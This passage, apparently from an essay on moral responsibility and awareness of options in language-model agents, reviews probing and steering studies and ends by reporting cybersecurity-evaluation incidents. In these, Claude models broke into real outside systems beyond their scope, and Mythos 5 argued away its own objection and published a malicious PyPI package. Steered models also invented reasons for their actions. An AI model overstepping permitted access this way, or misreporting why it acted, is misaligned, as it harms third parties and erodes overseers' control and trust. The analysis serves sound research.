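Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked directly for unused alternatives. They trained small language models to find a route through a network from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order. Each network has two correct routes and one decoy, and the decoy shares no intermediate points with either correct route. For each prompt that a model solved, the researchers compressed its activations from before the answer into a short code. They then compared how much this code revealed about the correct route that the model didn't take and about the decoy:

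ratio = I(activations; unused correct route) / I(activations; decoy)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A ratio above 1 means the activations carried more information about the unused correct route. The researchers trained some models to predict only the next token and others to predict several at once.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: solved | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: solved |
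|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, though much less clearly for the long routes. The activations also revealed more about the second stop on a short route than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal, as a person might when solving a maze on paper.

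This is good evidence of content, and the last result is a hint about computation. But the measure is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model had the other route active on a particular occasion. The researchers also didn't test influence. To find any route, a model has to work out which points connect to the goal, and information about the unused route may be left over from that work. The models were also tiny by current standards and had learned only route-finding.

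Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, studied a general-purpose model, Llama-3.2 3B, as it reasoned through multiple-choice mathematics questions. In one question, a shop makes a 10 per cent profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost the shop 25, so the correct answer is a 3 per cent profit. The model wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and arrived at a 3 per cent loss.

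To see which answers were still open at each token, the researchers swapped in other likely tokens, let the model continue from there many times, and recorded the spread of final answers. Until the word "loss", many continuations reached the correct answer, and after it very few did. Steering towards the correct answer also worked fairly well up to that word and hardly at all afterwards. Across the tokens of this answer, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the original chance of reaching the correct answer.

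Zur and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the spread of Llama's answers from its activations at a single token. On ten questions, the probe's average loss was 0.11, where zero is a perfect prediction. A probe that used another model's activations on the same text, those of Gemma-2 2B, had a loss of 0.19, and treating all answers as equally likely gave 1.53. Most of the information can therefore be extracted from the text by another model, but Llama's own activations seem to add some information about which answers Llama might give. Some of the difference could arise because Gemma-2 2B is smaller and extracts less from the text.

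The steering result is more useful here because it suggests that the model could still have given a different answer until a fairly specific moment. Neither result shows that the model compared the answers or worked out any that it didn't give.

### A search that came up empty

In experiments with stricter conditions, Sion looked for representations of the unchosen alternatives and mostly failed to find them. Sion gave four models puzzles, each with a list of rules connecting arbitrary labels, two possible opening moves (A and B), and rewards at the ends of the routes. Only Gemma-4-31B was good enough at the puzzles to be worth studying. It chose correctly in all 60 two-step puzzles and 48 of the 60 four-step ones.

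Sion recorded Gemma's activations just before it answered and trained a probe to identify, from six candidates, the second stop on the route Gemma was about to reject. The puzzles came in pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe got both right. Guessing would succeed on 1/6 × 1/6 of the pairs, or about 0.028. In the main test of 293 new pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

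The probe's failure with the rejected route is very weak evidence that Gemma drops that route from its activations. When Sion checked the probe on easier tasks, it couldn't reliably identify even labels that appeared in the prompt as part of the chosen route.

A better probe compared Gemma's state before the answer with its activations from when it had read each label. It got about 0.69 of the pairs right, but this was also weak evidence that Gemma represents the rejected route. Only two labels in each puzzle could be a second stop, so identifying the one on the chosen route is enough to work out the one on the rejected route. A procedure that used this elimination scored 0.818.

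For the last experiment, Sion built pairs of puzzles in which the chosen route stays the same while the rejected branch changes. In one puzzle, the rejected branch's left fork leads to a reward and its right fork to a dead end, and in the other puzzle they are reversed. The rules that differ come late in the prompt, after the relevant labels, so the model's activations for those labels are identical in both puzzles. A decoder that used only the labels and the model's choice would give the same answer for both puzzles and get one wrong, scoring 0.5. To do better, a probe needs information from the model's state just before the model answers.

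The probe scored 0.521, which is not significantly better than 0.5 (p = 0.18). This time it passed its checks, with an accuracy of 0.886 at identifying the first stop on the chosen route from twelve candidates and 0.756 at identifying which fork of the chosen branch continued.

Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan counted a pair as a success only if both answers were right, and it set the chance level at 0.25, which is correct for independent guesses. But if a probe has no information about the right answers and tends to give opposite answers to the two puzzles, both will be right half the time. In a simulation of such a probe, the original rule gave a false positive every time.

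There are several reasons not to conclude that the rejected route was absent. Sion tested one model at one point in its processing with one kind of probe, so the information could have been elsewhere or in a form the probe couldn't read. Sion could also have missed a small effect. If the true advantage over chance were 0.02, even a further test with 600 groups of puzzles would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, which is partly why Sion didn't run one. When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, the probe scored 0.703, while simpler decoders without the model's final state stayed near 0.5. The combination of that state and the labels therefore probably contained some information about the rejected route.

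The choice of target matters even more for awareness of options. Gemma's instructions were to answer A or B, so both options were in its context window from the start. The probe targeted the later stops on the rejected route, which are consequences of taking that option. Anne can reject the telephone call without thinking about who would pick up or what she would say. Similarly, Gemma could have represented B as an option and rejected it on a rough estimate of its value. If the negative result reflects a real absence, it shows how far Gemma had worked out the consequences of the rejected option, but leaves open whether Gemma represented the option itself.

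### Choices that come before the reasoning

Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act, but in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found signs of the choice before the written reasoning. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests along with descriptions of tools such as a weather service. The right response was sometimes to use a tool and sometimes to answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool fit. They used a probe to try to predict from the activations whether the model would use a tool.

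The probe could predict whether the model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case with a tool call and one without, it ranked the case with the call higher over 90 per cent of the time, for both models and on two sets of requests. The early prediction also matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers steered the models along the direction that separates the two kinds of case. At the strongest settings, this flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model, the requests and which way they steered. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none, so the early signal seems to have some influence on the choice.

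But the request alone is often enough to predict whether the model will call a tool. If someone asks about the weather and there is a weather tool, anybody could predict a tool call, and the model may register that the case is easy without having decided what to do. The probe also puts every response without a tool call into one group, so it can't distinguish a model that is about to ask for missing information from one that is about to guess, which is the difference that matters for the prescription agent.

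*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines choices that are harder to predict from the prompt. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, reasoning before each move. For 1,276 moves, the researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and made the agent choose immediately.

The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 cases, the researchers could also find where the text commits to a move. In all but one of these, the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier.

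The six changes are some of the best evidence that the options a model rejects were candidates during its reasoning. For part of the reasoning, the agent would have made a different move from its eventual one if it had had to stop there. The preferences became steadily firmer, and at the last point checked they matched the agent's actual move every time. This counts against the objection that the interruption produces the preference, as when someone blurts out an answer under pressure.

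A tool call is often predictable before the model writes any reasoning, while a move on the grid is decided during the reasoning. This is roughly what we would expect if the model makes easy choices early. In both studies, the written reasoning is a late and incomplete record of the choice.

### Readable but not used

Okcu and colleagues found good reason to doubt that a model uses whatever researchers can read in its activations. From the activations at the end of a stretch of reasoning, they could read fairly well how firmly the agent preferred one move. But when they steered those activations towards a particular move, the agent switched to it in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as when they steered in a random direction. Even when they replaced the whole state over the last twelve tokens with the state from another decision, the agent made the other decision's move only 20.8 per cent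 of the time.

Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added one sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched when it had given its first choice less than a 70 per cent chance, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that chance was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the first choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, got a similar result with the same model in a simpler grid world. They could partly read the agent's upcoming moves from its activations. Replacing activations in one layer at a time didn't change what the agent did, but replacing them in every layer at once, at certain positions, did. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information, because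 the model may store it in many places and use the unedited copies.

Their results also bear on when to look for rejected options. A probe predicted the next move with 66 per cent accuracy from activations after the reasoning, compared with 42 per cent from activations before it. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave better predictions, though accuracy was low in both cases. Sion looked for rejected options just before the answer, which may be a poor time if reasoning narrows a model's activations to what it is about to do.

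Studies of stories also show that probes can sometimes read upcoming events from a model's activations even when steering fails to control them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes on the models' activations to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than guessing from how common each kind of event was for at least four events ahead, but they beat predictors that had only the story so far for just the next event. Steering OLMo towards or away from social events changed how many it wrote. In a smaller trial, the same method failed with Gemma, although the next event was at least as easy to read from Gemma's activations as from OLMo's.

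So a successful probe for an option doesn't show that an agent is in Anne's position. Even if researchers found "ask the doctor" in Agent B's activations, it might have as little effect as the rhymes in most of Ma and Rui's models. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't show this either. In three cases where the grid agent walked into a wall, researchers asked it about the wall in a separate run, and it correctly answered that there was one in that direction. The answers show that the agent could produce the fact when asked, as Beth could have, but not whether the fact was active when it moved.

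### Options in the written reasoning

Agent A writes that it could ask the doctor but that the queue is long, and then approves the prescription. This sentence isn't reliable evidence of how A chose, because A may have already settled on approving before writing it, and may have invented the reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues show a model inventing a reason in this way. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user wanted the song, that the tool was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

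Such reasoning was common. In one set of tests, steering made this model use a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two other language models classified the reasoning and agreed on 58 of the 62 cases. They judged that the reasoning relied on invented facts or intentions in 53 of these, and that it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it in the other five. The written reasoning never mentions the steering, which was the real cause. Since the model probably had no way of detecting the steering, these tests are a harsh way to judge its honesty, but they do fairly test whether the written reasoning explains the choice.

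Models also misdescribe how they do ordinary calculations. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit along separate paths, then combined the two.

All this makes it harder to know why a model acted as it did, but it matters less for whether the model was aware of an option. Suppose Anne tells herself that it's too close to closing time to ring, when really she dislikes talking to this doctor. She is wrong about her reason, but she had the call in mind. Agent A may also be wrong that the queue was its reason, but it wrote "ask the doctor" before it approved the prescription, when it could still have changed course. Even if its preference had settled by then, the experiment with added sentences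 suggests that a settled preference can often be reversed.

A more serious worry is that the sentence might be a formality. Training can teach a model to list alternatives because graders like to see them, and an agent might write "options: approve, reject, query" above every prescription, whatever the dose, then ignore the list when deciding. The added sentences don't rule this out, because they asserted that a different move was correct, and merely mentioning an option presumably has less effect.

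Researchers could check by editing A's reasoning and letting it continue. They might add that the queue can wait, or that this patient has bled before. If A then asks the doctor, it was treating the option as a real possibility. If A approves the prescription whatever they add, the list may be a formality, but A might also be like a pharmacist who knows she could ring the doctor and doesn't care. A test of only the final choice would miss her awareness of the option. Researchers could therefore also check whether the option affects anything else A does, such as telling the next shift that nobody has checked the dose with the doctor.

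Agent B is harder to test because there is no sentence to edit. It may be best to start with Anthropic's method for listing the words that an activation disposes a model to say. If "doctor" or "ask" appeared on the list as B approved the prescription, researchers could suppress "approve", as they suppressed "rabbit", and see whether B sent a query instead. An agent that can't approve has few other options, so B would also have to send queries more often than it did when "approve" was suppressed for prescriptions with an ordinary dose.

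## What each position implies about blaming a model

Suppose researchers ran that test and Agent B never sent a query, so that the idea of asking the doctor was in its weights and apparently nowhere else. Whether B is to blame for the patient's bleed then depends on whether B was aware of the option in the way that blame requires, and on whether anyone can sensibly blame a language model for anything. These questions are easy to confuse, but they are separate. An agent might have had the safer course in mind and still not be the kind of thing that can be blamed, while a model that people can properly blame in general might have a good excuse for what it did on Friday evening.

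### Verdicts on the five agents

The table covers only awareness. Assuming the agents have beliefs, it shows whether each one meets the epistemic condition for direct blame with respect to the option of querying the dose. "Easy retrieval" is Levy's later test without the online condition. That condition would excuse B and perhaps even A.

| Agent | Conscious awareness | Stored belief | Easy retrieval | Capacity |
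|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes that it could ask, then approves | met | met | met | met |
| B: option in the weights, one cue away | not met | met | met | met |
| C: option in the weights, cluttered window | not met | met, but without a fair opportunity | not met | probably not met |
| D: option in neither weights nor window | not met | not met | not met | depends on its training |
| E: option in the manual only | not met | depends on whether the manual counts as memory | probably not met | depends on how it usually does |

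All four positions agree that A was aware of the option. But Zimmerman and Rosen would blame A only if it also believed that approving was wrong overall, and writing that it "probably should" ask may not amount to that belief. Their verdict also assumes that writing such a sentence counts as having a thought. A philosopher who holds that a conscious belief has to feel like something might mark every entry in the first column "not met".

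The positions differ on B just as they did on Beth, but with B, researchers can rerun the same evening. They could give it the prescription a hundred times with "Are you sure?" added and a hundred times with some other ordinary cue, then count how often it queries the prescription. That would put a number on Levy's "large range" of cues, although someone would still have to choose the cues and decide how many queries are enough.

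A hundred replays without any cue would be harder to interpret. If B picks its words partly at random, it might send a query in five of the hundred. The copies that queried and the copies that approved would have had the same weights and the same text, so only chance would determine which ones remembered to query. Levy worries that remembering is similarly a matter of chance in people.

C is a difficult case for the view that a stored belief is enough. Blaming C seems harsh, because it had the belief and asked itself the right question but still didn't recall the belief. The middle position avoids this difficulty because it also requires a fair opportunity to bring the belief to mind. Defenders of the capacity view can say that the alarm reports and angry messages interfered with a capacity that C still had.

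Only the capacity view can give a reason to blame D, and only if D could have worked out from the address on the form that writing to the doctor was an option. If its training made even that thought unlikely, D has a better excuse than the version of Dina who threw away the invitation to a course, because D had no say in its training.

Zimmerman and Rosen, who hold the stricter positions, trace blame for ignorance back to an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. A person has decades of earlier acts, but if Chalmers is right that each conversation is a separate agent, a model has only what it did earlier in the same conversation. This leaves the stricter positions fewer grounds for blaming a model, since tracing its ignorance further back soon leads to decisions by its developers.

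A cue such as "Are you sure?" probably wouldn't be enough for E, because it doesn't point to the manual. Whether E could have used the sentence anyway depends on how often it uses such sentences in similar tasks. Replays can show how often it does, but not which tasks count as similar, which was already a problem for the capacity view.

### Whether a model broadcasts anything

Levy's later view also requires integration, which in people depends on broadcasting information across the brain. If nothing in a model works like that, Levy would have to excuse all five agents, including A.

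Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, apply global workspace theory to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with parts for tasks such as memory and planning. They argue that if the theory is right, such agents may already meet its conditions for consciousness or could easily be made to. The parts communicate through text. In a prescription agent built this way, a note that the dose is high could reach both the part that plans and the part that writes messages.

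However, a shared channel doesn't guarantee integration. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied small networks in which one part has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. The network needs both to locate the football. The first part might send the holder's name for the second to look up, or send the finished answer for the second to pass on. In both cases, the network answers correctly when the channel is intact and fails if researchers cut it.

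He and Wu separated the two by swapping in a message from another story. Originally, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the story that supplies the new message, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. The second part answers "room" if it ignores the new message, "kitchen" if it only passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combines the message with the information it already has. Their main design, a language model with 6.9 million weights, gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97 per cent of cases. Another design made almost no use of its channel. Two further models differed only in their training data, yet one combined the information and the other only passed it on.

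A language agent's layout isn't enough to meet Levy's condition. If the planning part receives "query the dose" and merely copies it into a list, it hasn't combined that option with anything the agent knows about bleeding. To test whether it combines them, researchers would have to change the message and see whether the plan changes in a way that draws on both the message and that knowledge.

The evidence from within a single large model is more encouraging. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment on a model that was reading Spanish. The researchers replaced the model's internal concept of Spanish with that of French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for the country's old currency, it said the franc instead of the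 peseta. But it kept writing in Spanish. Several kinds of reasoning used the same concept, while routine next-word prediction continued without it, much as Kenneth Parks kept driving while sleepwalking.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found related patterns in several families of models that process both images and text. Changing an internal concept redirected the models' answers to questions that needed multi-step reasoning. Concepts became readable early in training, but the models became able to reliably select the one a question called for only later. Huang and Wang don't claim that the models are conscious.

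Levy's account also requires broadcast information to interact with the agent's values. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in the workspace. Removing those concepts eliminated most of the improvement. Something that works like a value can therefore enter the workspace and affect what the model does. This doesn't settle whether the value is the model's own, though people also get many of their values from training they didn't choose.

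Dehaene and colleagues list several differences between the model and the brain besides the missing feedback loops. In people, for example, information enters the workspace suddenly or not at all, while later analyses found only some behaviour of this kind in the model. Written reasoning may partly replace the loops, because the model reads back what it has written. That would help Agent A but not Agent B, whose option never reached the workspace or the written reasoning.

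### Knowing that the act is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, examined which of the usual conditions for responsibility a machine could never meet. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, and see no obstacle there or in most of the epistemic condition. On their view, a machine can represent the consequences of an act and the alternatives to it, and can learn to sort acts into permissible and impermissible ones. They also adopt Levy's test of easy retrieval and argue that machines can pass it. It is plausible that they can, but Agent C shows that a machine can pass the test for one piece of information and fail it for another.

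For Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, the obstacle to blaming a model is the requirement that an agent be aware of its own action as its own. For example, Marta takes a substance that turns an infected person's nose a different colour, but bad light hides the change, so she goes out to the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she knows that Marta is doing something dangerous but not that she herself is, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would not hold her responsible. A prescription agent could be in the same position if it read in a shared log that Agent B had approved an overdose but didn't recognise itself as Agent B.

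A name or label for itself wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still have to know that the label was its own. Some philosophers explain this first-person knowledge by conscious experience. Sebastián has elsewhere tried to explain it by how living things maintain themselves, and a machine might also maintain itself. The paper therefore leaves open whether machines can be responsible.

The best reply is to deny, as Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor do, that first-person thoughts are a special kind of representation. If they are right, the main obstacle disappears, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, who mention this view in a footnote, accept that the common reluctance to hold machines responsible would lack good grounds. Semler also cites Cappelen and Dever's argument that action doesn't require first-person states.

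The reply seems attractive because the agent in the log example could withdraw its own approval if it recognised itself, and researchers could test whether it does. There is also some evidence that models distinguish their own outputs from others. In Anthropic's workspace study, the word "fictional" became active when a model played a character other than Claude, and "BUT" became active when researchers made it begin a reply that went against its preferences. Dehaene and colleagues see signs of self-monitoring in such results but still count the model's sense of self among its main differences from people.

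### Blame without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a machine could be a moral agent even if it had no subjective experience, which is what "consciousness" means in the title. But Semler agrees with Levy that a moral agent needs access consciousness.

Semler considers four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none of them requires feeling. The first is action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't usually feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts. Someone could know that pain is bad, what causes it and how people try to avoid it without ever having felt it. The third is responding to moral reasons, which an agent can do if it notices that someone is in danger, counts this as a reason and would act differently if the facts were different. The fourth is moral understanding,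 which includes abilities such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a new case.

Semler tests the conclusion by imagining a being that works exactly like a human but has no experiences. It has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and might offer to compensate the victim. Semler doesn't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

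Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, though not with every kind. Semler's examples don't fully answer this. A man can understand that it matters how a workplace treats women, but he has other kinds of feelings to draw on. Semler admits that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without any consciousness, and asks Véliz's side to explain what a little feeling adds.

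A stronger reply to Semler starts from blame rather than understanding. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe blame as something a wrongdoer deserves, and count guilt among its forms. A being without feelings can't feel guilty, and no punishment is unpleasant for it. Semler accepts that some kinds of praise would be out of place for such an agent, such as praise meant to make it happy, but thinks it could still be praiseworthy. That seems right if blame is a judgement about how an agent handled its reasons. It is much less convincing if the point of blame is to make wrongdoers feel bad about what they did, and Semler concedes that defenders of emotion-based theories of responsibility will resist the argument.

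Even if Semler is right, the table stays the same, because the argument concerns what it takes to be a moral agent at all, not what an agent must have in mind on a particular occasion. Semler also says that simple chatbots don't qualify as moral agents, and expects the necessary capacities to be hard to build.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are responsible for anything, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Keshet holds that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, not just to the people who read its output, and must be able to take its acts as its own. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, but Keshet says this variation isn't choice. Keshet thinks written reasoning doesn't make the model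 responsible either, because the model produces it by the same process.

Keshet is right about the random draw. In the earlier example with two notes, the better cue gave "query" a probability of 25 per cent, so an agent that sampled from those probabilities would query the dose one time in four, and nobody should praise it for a lucky draw. But if its operator removed the randomness by making it always pick the most likely word, it would still approve a dangerous dose. If the agent chooses at all, it must do so in the processing that makes "approve" more likely than "query". The best reply to Keshet is that reasons can affect this processing.

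During a security test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the incident with and without changes to the text. Without changes, the model acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made hardly any difference, which makes sense because the model already thought the company was real. A banner prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator reduced the figure to zero. These results are some evidence that the model responded to whether it had permission, and not simply to any new text.

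Keshet would answer that these are statistical correlations, and that the model doesn't recognise a reason as a reason. But Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, which Keshet claims to respect, requires a regular and understandable pattern of responses to reasons, and Opus 4.7 showed at least part of one. Keshet also says that developers use sampling only after training. That is no longer true of models trained by reinforcement learning, because developers sample their answers during training and reward the good ones.

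The point about commitment is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authority to enter the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When then asked who had given that authority, it answered every time that its actions weren't in fact permitted. A person who abandoned a claim so readily probably wasn't very committed to it.

The dispute over belief also bears on whether a model's states mean anything to it. Keshet relies on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols doesn't produce understanding. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller instead follow Nicholas Shea, who holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about the world that the system uses to do its task, and if a process such as learning has stabilised that use. Keshet doesn't respond to that kind of theory in detail.

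### Four models that broke into real systems

Opus 4.7 was one of four Claude models that broke into real outside systems during such tests. Each had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a fictional target. The instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they could attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had found the fourth case and decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

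An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was plainly thinking about stopping. It accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task had become impossible and tried to abort. The command failed because of a fault in the test software, and the model tried seven more times. Between the first attempt and the end of the session, it broke into another organisation's machine and read someone's personal information. The fault only prevented it from ending the session, so it could still have left that machine alone. The question of whether it had permission never appeared in its written reasoning, and the possibility that the machine might have nothing to do with the test appeared only rarely.

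After 24 hours, a test shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model then spent a long time considering whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it wasn't, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always did so when the researchers began its reasoning by stating that the company was real, and never when they began it by stating that everything was simulated.

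Anthropic also replayed the run with instructions that gave the model a command for ending the task if a fault had made it impossible, and promised no penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This suggests that it could easily be prompted to stop, but not that it had overlooked stopping in the original run. The new instructions gave it a working command and permission as well as a reminder that it could stop, and the replay doesn't show which of these made the difference.

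Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that programmers install most Python software from. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation and took more than a thousand further actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

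This case resembles the version of Anne who has talked herself into it by the time she reaches for the tablets. Mythos 5 had considered a reason not to publish, so it was presumably aware that it could choose not to. But when it published, it no longer wrote that it was doing wrong. Zimmerman and Rosen would therefore excuse the act itself, unless the model knew earlier that it was reasoning badly. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and found only weak signs of unwritten doubts in its activations.

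Levy's test gives different results at different times. Anthropic interrupted copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th. The model could apparently retrieve the danger easily when it made the plan, but not when it carried the plan out. Blame for publishing would then have to derive from the earlier decision.

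The capacity view gives more grounds for blame. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence alone, they took 79 per cent of it as a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model had the ability to recognise what it was seeing. But the copies did not have the long history that seems to have biased the original, just as Carla was away from the noise when she remembered at home.

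Anthropic also inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. When this message was the last thing in the context window, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time. When three turns of its own activity followed the message, it stopped 40 per cent of the time. Without the message, it never stopped. The message is an order as well as a reminder, but the same order had less effect when it was further back in the context, so some of the failure seems to depend on what was active in the model at the time.

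In all four cases, the models could apparently think of stopping without much help, and one repeatedly tried to stop. Agents B and C, by contrast, see the danger but don't think of the safer course. The Claude models had a safer course available but either argued away the reason for taking it or never considered whether they needed permission. In these cases, the positions disagree less about whether the models were aware of the alternative than about whether they were aware of doing wrong.

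### What developers could have named

Developers controlled much of this. In July, Anthropic said that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Developers can also provide a working exit, tell the model that using it carries no penalty, and repeat the limits shortly before the model acts, since limits stated only once, early on, lose much of their effect within a few turns.

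Anthropic has built tasks that can't be completed legitimately and that reward a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

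The same epistemic condition applies to the people who made that decision. They had the other version in front of them, so all four positions would count them as aware of the alternative. Given what they knew then, they didn't think passing it up was wrong.
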